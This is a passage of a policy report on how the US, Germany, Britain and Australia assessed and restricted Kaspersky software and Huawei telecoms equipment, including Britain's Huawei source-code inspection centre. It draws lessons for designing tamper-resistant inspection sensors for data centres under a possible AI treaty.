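In August 2021, the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to investigate Kaspersky's sales to private customers as well, and nearly three years later Commerce banned them. According to International Trade Insights, the ban was the department's first such action under its powers over foreign technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) lists three risks: Russia's jurisdiction over the company, the software's access to sensitive data, and the opportunity to install malware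 or withhold updates. Commerce considered the software's effectiveness at catching viruses irrelevant.

Kaspersky submitted its defense and proposed safeguards in January 2024. Commerce answered the company point by point in a confidential appendix, but the published text gives the main reasons for refusing.

| What Kaspersky argued or offered | Why Commerce refused |
|---|---|
| Changes to its American operations and staff | Employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have access to the technical systems |
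| Staff in Russia see only aggregated data or data not attributable to a person | Managers can change internal policies at will, and engineers can bypass them by building in vulnerabilities |
| Existing safeguards keep malicious code out of customers' devices | The company need not insert any code, because it could tell Russian hackers which devices run vulnerable software |
| Further technical and operational measures | They would not stop the company from withholding signatures or misusing its access to the kernel |

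The Commerce Department wrote that none of the measures against misuse of customers' data was "completely effective". Almost no complex software could meet that standard, so the standard alone cannot explain the ban. More importantly, Kaspersky did not dispute its duty to comply with FSB requests. Commerce thought changes in the United States would do little while the American business remained tied to the foreign one.

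Kaspersky said after the decision that it had also offered to let an independent third party check its updates and the data it received. The published determination does not discuss this offer separately, but it includes the objection that vulnerabilities could be introduced during software design, which took place mostly outside the United States. A reviewer of updates might well miss a subtle flaw of that kind.

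The ban prohibited new contracts after July 20, 2024, and updates after September 29. It did not require anyone to uninstall the software, but antivirus software soon loses much of its value without new signatures. That September, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had arranged the switch to keep its customers protected, but many were surprised to find a program they had never chosen. The switch was harmless, but it showed that Kaspersky had the power Commerce had described, since it could change the software on its customers' computers without their choosing it.

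Commerce exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence, training and consulting services if they were purely informational. An American company may still read Kaspersky's reports about hackers but may not buy its software. This suggests that Commerce objected mainly to the software's access to computers. Congress, by contrast, had excluded all of the company's products and services.

### Germany, Britain and Australia

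Germany's information security agency, BSI, issued its warning on March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. BSI reasoned that a Russian maker might carry out an attack itself, be forced to, or be hacked and used against its own customers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the agency had no proof of a concrete threat from the products. BSI recommended, but did not require, that users replace the software rather than simply switch it off.

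Kaspersky (2022) called the decision political. That was true in the sense that the war had changed Germany's relations with Russia while the software was much the same, but a supplier's government can become more dangerous without any change to the product. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*, a higher administrative court upheld the warning in April 2022, reasoning that antivirus programs count as having security gaps because of how they work. The agency therefore did not need to find a flaw specific to Kaspersky.

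BSI has kept its warning in place despite several attempts to have it removed. Under German law, it must take down a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. In letters from January 2026 (*Kaspersky-Warnung*), Jochen Michels, Kaspersky's head of public affairs in Europe, argued that nearly four years had passed without an incident. He also listed new audits and a high security rating from Spain's national cryptology center. He quoted minutes from December 2025 in which a BSI department head warned that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason, and he said the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it. Michels is an interested party and chose the quotations. BSI has since confirmed that its reasons have not changed, according to heise online's *Kaspersky*.

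Four years without an incident are weaker evidence than Michels suggests. If Russia could get into German computers through the software, it might save that access for a serious crisis, and until then the record would look the same as if it had no access. Good behavior can therefore hardly ever clear a supplier of this suspicion. A foreign treaty sensor that had worked properly for years would have the same problem.

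Britain based its advice on how sensitive a system was. In December 2017, the National Cyber Security Centre advised departments not to use Russian antivirus software where Russian access to the data would endanger national security. It was also discussing with Kaspersky how to verify that British data would not reach the Russian state, and it did not tell ordinary households to remove the software. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the centre asked public bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and other likely targets to reconsider their use of Russian products. It said it had no evidence that Russia intended to use commercial products to harm British interests, but did not find this reassuring.

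Australia waited until February 2025 to ban the software across its federal government. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* (2025) gave agencies until April 1 to remove all Kaspersky products and web services and prevent new installations. The department cited an unacceptable risk of foreign interference, espionage and sabotage, and CyberInsider reports that it also wanted to send a signal to operators of critical infrastructure.

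These governments feared spying and sabotage, which any antivirus maker has the means to commit. The United States and Germany singled out Kaspersky because of Moscow's power over the company, whether through legal compulsion or less formal pressure. Because inspection has limits, the company could not easily clear itself with audits and code reviews. Dependence on Kaspersky mattered less, although the US Commerce Department worried that Russia could order the company to withhold malware signatures. Neither government thought it had to prove past misuse in public.

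### A sensor with no outbound connection and no updates

Much of Commerce's case against Kaspersky would not apply to a rival's network tap if nobody could change its firmware and it could not transmit data out of the building. The tap would store its hashes until inspectors collected them, and the host would check the records before they left. The tap's maker could not send it a malicious update, change its rules overnight or log in from abroad. The maker also could not weaken the tap by withholding signature updates, because it would not need them.

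Removing a sensor's outbound connection would probably not be enough by itself to make the sensor acceptable. The 2017 DHS order covered Kaspersky Private Security Network, a version of the company's cloud service that ran inside a customer's own infrastructure. The order gives no separate reason for including it, and DHS may have done so only to make the list complete. But a customer who keeps all data inside still has to trust the code and signatures that come in.

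Fixed firmware would close that route, but it would not remove a function that someone had built in before delivery, so Commerce's worry about vulnerabilities from the design stage would remain. A tap on an outside link also reads whatever arrives from the internet. Anyone who can send data to the data center could therefore send a pattern that activates a dormant function, even if the tap has no connection of its own.

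The host could limit what such a function achieves. If the tap received only a copy of the light in an optical fiber, it could not interrupt the traffic. It could still hide secrets in its records, but a tap that stored one 32-byte hash every second would produce only about 2.8 megabytes a day. Even if every byte were stolen data, copying out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take nearly a thousand years. However, an encryption key can fit into a single hash, so the host would need to recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic before releasing them. Kaspersky's customers could not make that check on an encrypted link.

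A government's legal power to compel the maker of an offline tap with fixed firmware would matter mostly before delivery. The FSB could approach Kaspersky at any time and, if the company complied, reach computers that already ran its software. A ministry that wanted to corrupt the tap would have to act during its design or manufacture, and the host could examine the tap before installing it. Inspection could still miss tampering, however, and each replacement unit would give the ministry another chance.

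Commerce's argument that Kaspersky could help hackers without inserting any code is harder to answer. The inspecting side would learn about the data center from its visits and from accurate sensor readings, and it could pass what it learned to its intelligence services. Cutting the sensor's connection would not prevent this, because the inspecting side is supposed to receive the readings. The agreement would have to limit what the sensor records.

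A host that insisted on "completely effective" safeguards would reject this tap too. If it compared p × H with C instead, it could reach a different answer than for antivirus software. H might be larger, because the data center could contain some of the country's most valuable secrets. But C would include the loss of the treaty, whereas federal agencies gave up $54,000 in licenses and could buy another product.

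Germany's warning shows how quickly a government's estimate of p can rise when relations deteriorate. The estimate for a treaty sensor might rise in the same way, just when the two sides most needed evidence about each other's data centers. Germany had to consider what Russia might order Kaspersky to send in its next update. A rival could not send updates to a sensor with fixed firmware, so the host would have less reason to remove it in a crisis.

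## The United Kingdom's inspection and removal of Huawei equipment

Kaspersky opened its source code to governments only after the United States had turned against it. Britain had begun a much deeper inspection of Huawei seven years earlier, while British telephone companies were still buying Huawei's equipment. This became the longest public trial of accepting a distrusted vendor's technology on condition of inspection. It ended when the government ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks, although the inspectors never reported a backdoor.

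Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it bid successfully for work on a major upgrade of BT's network. It later won contracts with Vodafone, O2, Sky and other operators. In 2010 the company and the government agreed on safeguards, and that November the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

### Who ran the evaluation center

Huawei owned and fully funded the center and employed its staff. But the staff had to be British nationals who could pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that intelligence staff need. Their primary obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over the work. The managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ, which chose his successor jointly with Huawei.

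A parliamentary committee questioned this arrangement in 2013. The National Security Adviser reviewed it and concluded that keeping the center inside Huawei was the best way to get complete access to the company's products, code and engineers. But he recommended closer supervision, so the government set up an Oversight Board in 2014. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired the board with a Huawei executive as his deputy, and the other members came from government, BT, Vodafone and Huawei. If members disagreed, GCHQ could decide, but the board adopted its reports unanimously, so Huawei's executives agreed to the criticism in them.

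The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters and found only minor problems. One, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, was that Huawei's British management had been setting the inspectors' bonuses without consulting the center's managers.

The center struggled to recruit inspectors. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications, made 12 offers and gained eight new employees, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*. Many applicants could not have obtained the required security clearance. The staff grew from 25 in 2014 to 39 in 2019, still a small team to inspect a company of Huawei's size. Governments that wanted to vet treaty sensors would recruit from the same scarce group of people who understand the technology well and can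 be trusted with secrets.

The inspectors tested products in two ways. In a product evaluation, they examined one piece of equipment by itself, partly with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they reproduced an operator's network as closely as they could and looked for ways to attack it. They ranked equipment by how exposed it was and how much damage a flaw could do, and rated radio equipment the greatest risk. The NCSC wanted them to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

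The Oversight Board could not keep a product out of a network, because it had no authority over what operators bought. One operator installed a Huawei system for text messages even though an evaluation had found problems with it. The operator expected to move later to a version that the evaluation center could evaluate, but it had not done so by the time of the board's *Annual Report 2018*.

### Matching the reviewed code to the running code

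Programmers write source code, and a set of tools, including a compiler, turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment executes. Inspectors can read source code far more easily than a binary, but only the binary runs in the network. To vouch for a product, they therefore had to establish that its source code was sound, confirm that the running binary came from that code, and identify which components Huawei had taken from other suppliers and whether anyone still maintained them.

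The center spent much of its effort checking that the source code it reviewed matched the binary that Huawei released. To do this, inspectors compile the source code themselves in the same build environment (the compilers, settings and libraries) and compare the result with Huawei's binary. If the two binaries match, and the operator has installed the one Huawei released, the inspectors have reviewed the right code. A build is repeatable if it gives the same result every time. The center aimed for binary equivalence, a slightly looser standard that allows the two binaries to differ if the inspectors can explain every difference, such as a date stamped into the file.

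The comparison fails if the source code is incomplete, if the inspectors cannot recreate the build environment, or if the tools produce different results from the same input. Huawei's products had all three problems.

The center first attempted the comparison in 2011, but it could not succeed because a team at Huawei's headquarters was sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the old one. For about six years, the inspectors had been reading code that they could not match to the equipment in use.

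Having the full source code did not solve the problem, because Huawei's build process was disorganized. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes build machines that still held code and files from earlier builds, tools that engineers had installed several times, and compilers that their makers no longer supported. Some components had the same version number but significantly different contents.

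The board stressed that even a perfect match between the two binaries is no evidence of good engineering or security, because a flaw in the source code will appear in both. A compromised compiler could also add the same backdoor to both. But without a match, an inspector who reads the source code learns little about the equipment in the network.

### What the Oversight Board found each year

| Report | Main findings | Conclusion |
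|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Technical work of consistently high quality; five product evaluations in the past year | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | Code improving but still below good industry practice | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | Huawei had supplied only part of its code and could not repeat its builds | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | One of four pilot products repeatable; a critical outside component about to lose support | Limited assurance |
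| 2019 | Serious and systematic engineering defects; no material progress | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight builds matched, but as a special project; new critical flaws | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | Reported flaws fixed, but no overall improvement in quality | Quality still below what the NCSC expected |

The early conclusions look too favorable in hindsight. The Oversight Board's 2017 report still judged the risks "sufficiently mitigated", although the board already knew that the inspectors had been working from incomplete code. It gave a less favorable assessment a year later, after the attempt to repair the builds had shown how serious the problems were.

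By 2018, after a great deal of work, the center could repeatably build one piece of broadband equipment from its source code. The board expected the same for three more pilot products within months and for every Huawei product in Britain by mid-2020. But no British operator managed to install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. By 2019 the NCSC had concluded that binary equivalence was "currently impractical at any useful scale" and that Huawei would do better to rebuild its whole build process.

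The center completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. It also compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station. The second version was supposed to include the company's improvements.

One test concerned OpenSSL, a free and widely used library of encryption code. Ideally, a product contains one current copy, so that engineers can repair a newly discovered flaw in one place. The older version of the base station software contained 70 full copies of four OpenSSL versions and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. The newer one was a real improvement, with six full and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

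The inspectors also counted calls to functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space reserved for it, a flaw attackers often exploit to take over devices. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11 percent of direct calls to memory-copying functions and 22 percent of calls to text-copying functions used unsafe versions. In some places, programmers had redefined a function with a safe name to run the unsafe one, so an auditor who trusted the name would have passed the code. The oversight board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

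Many Huawei circuit boards ran an old operating system from another company, in which all programs shared one memory space, so a flaw in one program could expose the others. The supplier was due to end normal support in 2020, well before the products reached the end of their lives. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35 percent in 2020, and 23 percent reached the end of their supported lives, which left a quarter still to update or replace.

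Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The NCSC thought the company had offered a budget but no plan. It had asked Huawei in 2010 for proper control of software versions and was still finding the same failures. Huawei had also made similar commitments since 2012.

Inspection improved somewhat in 2019. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* records that the center could now check binary equivalence for eight product builds. But Huawei had achieved this through a special effort for Britain, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei also kept changing its products. Four British operators used five different versions of its 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyze each one.

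That year the center found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband lines. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off other protections. A vendor's patch can therefore invalidate some of an inspection's findings, even if nobody intends harm.

### Poor engineering and state interference

The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, which left vulnerabilities that many different attackers could use. It did not believe that the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and said the 2019 report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019).

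The report did not confirm this, and the inspectors could not have done so. They could not show that the code they had read was the code in the network. An inspector also cannot easily tell a deliberate flaw from a careless one, since a programmer who leaves out a length check on purpose can always call it a mistake. One planted flaw would attract little attention among several hundred vulnerabilities.

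Whether a flaw comes from bad engineering or sabotage matters less for security than for blame. As with Kaspersky, attackers who know of an accidental flaw and can reach the equipment do not need a backdoor. The NCSC was somewhat reassured that most operators had arranged their networks in a way that made it hard for outsiders to communicate with the vulnerable equipment. It also knew of no case in Britain of anyone exploiting the flaws found in 2019.

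### From a 35 percent cap to removal

On January 28, 2020, after two reports that gave limited assurance, the British government decided that Huawei could stay. It advised operators to keep high-risk vendors away from sensitive sites and out of the core, the part of a network that directs traffic and manages customers' connections. It also advised them to cap such vendors' share of the access network, the masts and lines that connect customers to the core, at 35 percent.

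The cap mainly protected against sabotage and dependence. If all of an operator's Huawei base stations failed, or Huawei stopped supplying spare parts, most of the access network would still work. The cap did much less to prevent spying, because a single compromised base station could leak the traffic passing through it, whatever Huawei's share of the network.

According to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, operators could use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had designed a plan for managing the risks, and Huawei's plan included continued inspection by the Banbury center.

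American sanctions disrupted the plan by making Huawei's products harder to inspect. In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Huawei began to replace American components, and the inspectors found they would have to analyze the hardware more to be as confident in the new products. They expected this might limit how many products they could evaluate, and so how many Britain could use. In May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. The NCSC feared that it and the center could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products.

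The government reversed its decision on July 14, 2020. It told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that the January and July restrictions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

The NCSC's technical argument explains the end of new purchases better than the removal of installed equipment. The installed base stations contained the older chips, and the center had evaluated Huawei's early 5G equipment. Spare parts and later updates might have become harder to assess, but political pressure probably also contributed. Washington had urged its allies to exclude Huawei altogether, and in March a rebellion by Conservative members of Parliament had cut the government's majority to 24 in a vote on the subject.

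The US sanctions on Huawei also directly hindered the center's inspections. The center was part of Huawei's British company, so it was on the Entity List too, which delayed some purchases of testing tools. Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a separate company in November 2020.

The government relied on advice and agreements until the Telecommunications (Security) Act of November 2021. The Act allowed ministers to designate a vendor on national security grounds and give operators binding directions about its equipment. Operators that disobeyed could be fined up to 10 percent of turnover. In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and issued directions to 35 operators.

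| Date | Requirement for operators |
|---|---|
| From the end of 2020 | Buy no new Huawei equipment for 5G |
| From October 2022 | Install no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks, now as a legal duty |
| End of 2023 | Remove Huawei from the network core |
| End of 2027 | Remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks |

The deadline for the core was originally January 2023, but ministers extended it to lower the risk of outages. BT still missed the extended deadline, although only a small share of its traffic then depended on Huawei's core equipment. The last deadline is about a year away. It does not apply to full-fiber broadband, where operators may keep some Huawei equipment, so the risk will still need to be managed after 2027.

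TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has already closed the committee, citing "stronger departmental governance arrangements" as its replacement. These may work well, but outsiders will find them harder to judge than the committee, which publicly reported several hundred vulnerabilities in Huawei's products even though its deputy chairman worked for the company.

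### Whether inspection worked

The first argument for the British approach is that inspectors with access to source code found hundreds of weaknesses, which let Huawei repair many of them and showed operators where they needed extra protection. The Oversight Board saw these discoveries as a sign that the model was working, and Huawei made the same point in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*. The NCSC could offer even limited assurance only because it understood the defects fairly well, and in one urgent case in 2019 it used that understanding to direct Huawei's fix.

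The January 2020 decision also supports this view. Despite two very critical reports, the government thought it could contain the risk. It changed its mind after the sanctions threatened to make future products harder to inspect, without any new discovery of sabotage.

But inspection was supposed to provide confidence, and after 2018 the board could offer only a limited amount. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, acknowledged that the center had made Huawei's products more secure, but noted that much of the testing might be irrelevant to British networks if the tested code was not the deployed code. Huawei had rejected the center's analysis of its build problems in 2016, and the board later found those problems throughout the company's product lines. After ten years of access, the inspectors still did not have enough influence to change how Huawei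 worked.

Both views are right, but about different tasks. Britain's inspectors were good at finding flaws, but they could not establish that Huawei's equipment was safe. A telephone operator can tolerate equipment with known flaws if it limits who can reach that equipment. A host worried about a single leak of its most valuable AI model needs something closer to proof of safety, so the inspectors' failure is more relevant to treaty sensors than their success.

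The reasons for the failure are more encouraging, because engineers could plan for them in a new device. The inspectors had the skill and, after 2017, apparently the full source code. But they lacked a product that stayed the same long enough to inspect, and a manufacturer that could show exactly what had gone into it.

### A small device with a frozen design

The Oversight Board wrote in 2019 that a single good build of Huawei's software would "provide no confidence" in the product's long-term security, because later versions would follow and might be worse. This concern doesn't apply to a network tap with firmware that nobody can change, so the host needs only one good build.

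Inspectors could also examine a tap much more thoroughly than the center could examine Huawei's equipment. In 2019 the center had about 39 staff and completed 42 product evaluations, four evaluations of whole networks and several special reports, which is less than one person-year for each. The same team could spend a full year on one model of tap and read every line of its code several times.

The designers of a tap could make that code easy to check from the beginning, whereas Huawei's engineers tried to add repeatable builds to products that had grown for years without them. The tap's designers could require both governments to build the firmware on their own computers, with different compilers where possible, and refuse to approve it until each side could account for every bit. They could also leave out a general-purpose operating system and any library the tap does not need. One small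 program would contain fewer mistakes than hundreds of stray copies, so a planted flaw would be harder to conceal among them.

A host would also have more bargaining power than Britain had. Huawei equipment had been entering British networks for years before the center opened, so inspectors were reporting on products that operators already depended on. A host could insist on finishing the inspection before installing any sensors. If the builder sent incomplete source code, as Huawei did until 2017, the host could delay installation, although the agreement's other members might suspect it of stalling.

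Freezing the firmware would not be enough if the hardware changed, because binary equivalence covers the program but not the chip that runs it. Britain's trial failed because of new chips. The builder of a sensor could likewise lose access to a component because of sanctions or because a factory discontinued it, and the substitute would need vetting from the start. Buying enough chips for the life of the agreement from one production run would reduce that risk, but it would also make that run a very attractive target for tampering.

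The two sides would also have to decide who hears about a flaw first. Since 2012 the Banbury center had normally informed the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it found a vulnerability so serious that it delayed giving Huawei the full details until Britain had assessed the danger and taken precautions. A host that found a flaw in a rival's sensor would have even more reason to delay, since a full report would show the rival's government how to attack the device. Yet if the host disconnected the sensor without explanation, the inspecting side could suspect it of hiding a violation. The agreement could let the host disconnect a sensor for a few days on security grounds, provided inspectors could watch the site in the meantime.

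## Australia and Germany on confining foreign equipment to less sensitive parts

A host could accept a foreign device that nobody can fully inspect if the device could be confined to a place where it could do little harm. Britain planned in January 2020 to confine Huawei this way, by keeping it out of the network core and capping its share of the access network at 35 percent, but soon dropped the plan. Australia had similarly confined Huawei in its 4G networks, but abandoned the idea for 5G in 2018. Germany adopted its own version in 2024 and may now abandon it too.

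### Australia's decisions of 2012 and 2018

In 2012, Julia Gillard's Labor government barred Huawei from supplying the National Broadband Network, a government-owned project to bring fast internet to the whole country. News reports attributed the decision to cybersecurity concerns. Malcolm Turnbull, then the opposition's communications spokesman, promised to review the ban, but his coalition kept it after winning office, as the journalist Peter Hartcher recounts in *Red Zone*.

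The ban did not cover mobile networks. Huawei became Australia's largest supplier of 4G equipment, according to Jeremy Mitchell, its public affairs director in the country. Australia kept high-risk vendors at the edge of these networks, where radios and other equipment connect phones to the core.

The government changed course on August 23, 2018. In *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*, Morrison and Fifield (2018) warned that operators might fail to protect their 5G networks adequately if they involved vendors to which a foreign government would probably give "extrajudicial directions" that conflict with Australian law. The ministers did not define "extrajudicial", but it ordinarily means outside the courts, so a company may be unable to contest such an order before an independent judge.

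The guidance concerns what a government could order, so a vendor can fail the test without having received an order. It does not mention China, Huawei or ZTE, but Huawei immediately announced that the Australian government had told it both companies were banned from 5G (Engadget, 2018). Formally, the ministers were explaining operators' legal duty to protect their networks, which would take effect on September 18. The same law let the government issue directions to an operator.

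Australia's approach is broader than the American rules that name companies. A Chinese state laboratory that built a network tap might not be on any American list, but it would fail the Australian test. The guidance applies to telecommunications, so it would not automatically cover a tap in a data center, but the same officials would probably reason the same way about one.

The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025), part of the Department of Home Affairs, says the government's position has not changed. There is still no list of vendors or countries, and operators must judge whether a foreign government could direct a vendor, its suppliers, its factories or its support staff. But the centre concedes that some exposure may be unavoidable because only a few companies make certain components. In 2018 the ministers had found no combination of technical controls that would "sufficiently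 mitigate" the risks, while the 2025 text says that none will "completely mitigate" them, which is true of almost any technology. It tells operators to reduce the risks as far as they can.

### Why Australia stopped trusting the edge

In a 4G network, core functions such as identifying users, routing traffic and billing run on separate equipment in protected places, so a compromised radio has no direct access to them. 5G runs more of the network as software, which operators can place wherever it works best. Uses such as remote surgery need a very fast response, which is easier to achieve if the software runs close to the user. Sensitive functions therefore move closer to the radios they were once separated from.

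In a speech that October, Mike Burgess, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic spy agency, said that a threat anywhere in a 5G network would threaten all of it. He said he had advised the government to exclude high-risk vendors from the whole network (Burgess, 2018, *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*). Turnbull, who was prime minister when the government decided on the ban, had liked to say "the core is no more" in internal debates.

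British experts disagreed. Mitchell quotes Ian Levy, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who wrote in 2019 that operators could move security functions outward along with the core services. Levy expected British operators to move these services only as far as large metropolitan areas, and thought putting them in every base station would be "utterly crazy". Mitchell presented this as a verdict on Australian policy. Levy was describing a way to build a network, but his point still weakens the Australian argument, because if no sensible operator puts core functions in base stations, there is still a boundary between core and edge, though it is farther out.

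Simeon Gilding, a former ASD official who had worked on the question, replied in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020) that a mature 5G network needs to run any function wherever it is most efficient. Neither side has clearly been proved right so far. Australia's 2025 guidance still describes the functions as "gradually moving" toward the edge, much as the ministers did seven years earlier.

Gilding also pointed out that strong encryption can, at least in theory, protect data passing through equipment an adversary controls, but it cannot force the equipment to pass the data on. Anyone with access to the radios can stop people from communicating, and this was already true in 4G. Keeping Huawei at the edge had therefore protected Australia much better against spying than against sabotage.

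### The safeguards that ASD tested

Turnbull says he would have preferred to have all vendors available and repeatedly pressed Burgess for a way to manage the risk. According to Hartcher, ASD spent eight or nine months on the problem and began by assuming that Huawei would be in the network. Burgess asked hackers who normally break into foreign networks what they would do if a vendor worked for them.

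They listed more than 300 risks that would each need a countermeasure. The countermeasures included full and sole access to the source code, full access to the hardware schematics, and a rule that updates take place only in Australia. Together these went further than Britain's arrangement with Huawei. The Strategist welcomed the rejection of a rumored compromise that would have admitted some Huawei components and copied the British evaluation center.

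ASD concluded that even the full set would not be enough, mainly because Huawei would still control the design. A senior intelligence official told Hartcher that an outsider has to reverse-engineer a product to find a hidden function, whereas a government can ask the designers to include one, or to explain which existing command would switch the equipment off. Using an existing command requires no backdoor. ASD therefore considered equipment designed by Nokia or Ericsson and assembled in China less risky than equipment designed and made there by a Chinese company. By contrast, the newer American rules on routers and drones depend on where a product is made.

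Gilding gives more weight to maintenance and updates. A vendor needs access throughout a 5G network to keep its equipment working, and an operator may be "one update away from being owned", regardless of what an earlier code review found. He doubts that inspectors would spot an intelligence agency's malware in an urgent patch while the network is down and customers are complaining. The vendor's government could also deny involvement, and an operator that had spent billions on the equipment could not easily replace it.

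These accounts come from people who gave or received the advice, one of them anonymous. ASD has not published its list of countermeasures, so outsiders cannot check whether all of them failed or whether the decision rested on a few serious gaps. Politics may have played some part. Peter Dutton, the home affairs minister, says he told Turnbull that admitting Huawei was a red line, though Turnbull recalls no such ultimatum. Protectionism is a weaker explanation, because Australia had no large maker of mobile network equipment to protect.

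### Huawei's reply

Mitchell complained that Huawei could hardly meet security requirements that nobody had given it. He said that officials from Britain, Canada and New Zealand visited the company's headquarters every year, whereas Australia decided without firsthand knowledge. Burgess, however, said that ASD had consulted both operators and vendors. ASD may have asked Huawei for technical information without saying what would satisfy the agency. But if Huawei's control of its own designs was the decisive problem, a clear list of requirements would not have helped much.

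Mitchell also warned that operators would pay about 30 percent more for what he called the second-best technology. In a later submission on critical infrastructure, Huawei said it had a spotless security record in Australian rail, emergency radio and solar networks, and asked the government to test equipment continuously instead of banning vendors by country of origin. Britain's experience suggests that such testing would have found many flaws. But it would not have shown what China could make Huawei do later, which was ASD's concern.

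### Germany keeps the radios and replaces their control software

On July 11, 2024, Germany announced contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica that set different requirements for different parts of their 5G networks. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024), the operators must stop using critical Huawei and ZTE components in their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029, they must also replace the critical functions of the two companies' management systems in the access networks and in the transport networks, which carry traffic between base stations and the core.

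The ministry had examined whether a foreign government controls the manufacturers, whether they had taken part in activities harmful to Germany or its allies, and whether using their components fit the security policy of Germany, the EU and NATO. As in Australia, these questions are about the companies and their government, but Germany was more lenient than Australia and let most of the radio hardware stay.

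The interior minister, Nancy Faeser, had earlier proposed stricter terms. According to a Bundestag paper, in September 2023 she wanted operators to remove critical Chinese components from the core by January 1, 2026, and to reduce the Chinese share of their installed equipment. The contracts gave operators another year for the core and required new control software instead of a lower share.

heise online's *5G networks* describes the management system as the software that controls the antennas and base stations. An operator uses it to configure and monitor thousands of sites from a few offices. Anyone who controlled the system could disrupt much of the network with a handful of commands, so replacing it would remove the most convenient means of sabotage. It would also remove one way a vendor might see how the network is organized. The operator could keep its radios and spread the cost of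 the new software over five years.

This logic has a weakness, because a base station also runs its own software. A hidden function in Huawei's firmware could respond to a particular radio signal that need not pass through the new management system, or it could disable every base station on the same date without any signal. Operators would still depend on Huawei for firmware updates and spare parts. Semlali (2026), in *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, notes that the parts of these integrated systems are not always easy to replace with another maker's, so the trusted software may have to use interfaces that Huawei designed.

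The operators also had little to do to meet the first deadline. Heise online reported in 2024 that Huawei already played hardly any role in the three operators' core networks, that the operators had begun replacing its equipment years earlier, and that German networks contained no ZTE equipment. The harder part of the agreement is installing the new management software, which the operators have until 2029 to do.

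Outsiders cannot tell whether confinement has kept German networks safe. When members of parliament asked about security incidents involving Huawei equipment, the government refused to answer, even in classified form. It explained in the Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Verhinderung eines Datenabflusses über Telekommunikationskomponenten des Herstellers Huawei* (2026) that an answer might reveal how much German intelligence can detect.

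The reply also describes a gap in the rules on updates. Operators once had to notify the ministry before using a new critical component, and some software updates counted as new components. The law that replaced this rule does not require notification. A separate law requires certification of critical components, but officials have to decide case by case whether it covers an update. Germany has thus loosened one of its checks on the code received by the foreign hardware that remains in its networks.

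### Germany reconsiders

The federal network regulator has been revising its catalogue of security requirements and invited comments until January 16, 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. In early November, German media reported that the new catalogue would classify every function of a 5G base station as critical. The interior ministry could then ban base stations from particular manufacturers, as dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026) explains.

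| Part of the network | 2024 contracts | Plan reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | No critical Huawei or ZTE components after 2026 | No change reported |
| Management software for the access and transport networks | Critical functions replaced by the end of 2029 | No change reported |
| Base stations | Most hardware may stay | All functions classed as critical, so the ministry could ban a manufacturer |

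According to these reports, the regulator argues that base stations perform central security and control functions, need protection from foreign governments, and could cause outages beyond a single region. In 2020, Gilding made a similar argument about availability. If the regulator is right, replacing the management software would not be enough.

The regulator has not made a final decision or announced a date for the final catalogue, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost. All the network operators called the classification disproportionate in their comments, and Deutsche Telekom warned that it would put service quality at risk. Huawei objects to classifying all base station functions as critical without distinguishing between them. The operators have an interest in keeping equipment they have paid for, but they would also have to replace it while expanding their networks.

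### From the EU toolbox to compulsory phase-outs

The European Union at first left such choices to its members. In January 2020 they and the European Commission agreed on a non-binding toolbox of measures for 5G security. It advised governments to assess how risky each supplier was, restrict high-risk suppliers, exclude them from the most sensitive parts of the network where necessary, and keep operators from depending on a single vendor. The sensitive parts included management and access functions as well as the core.

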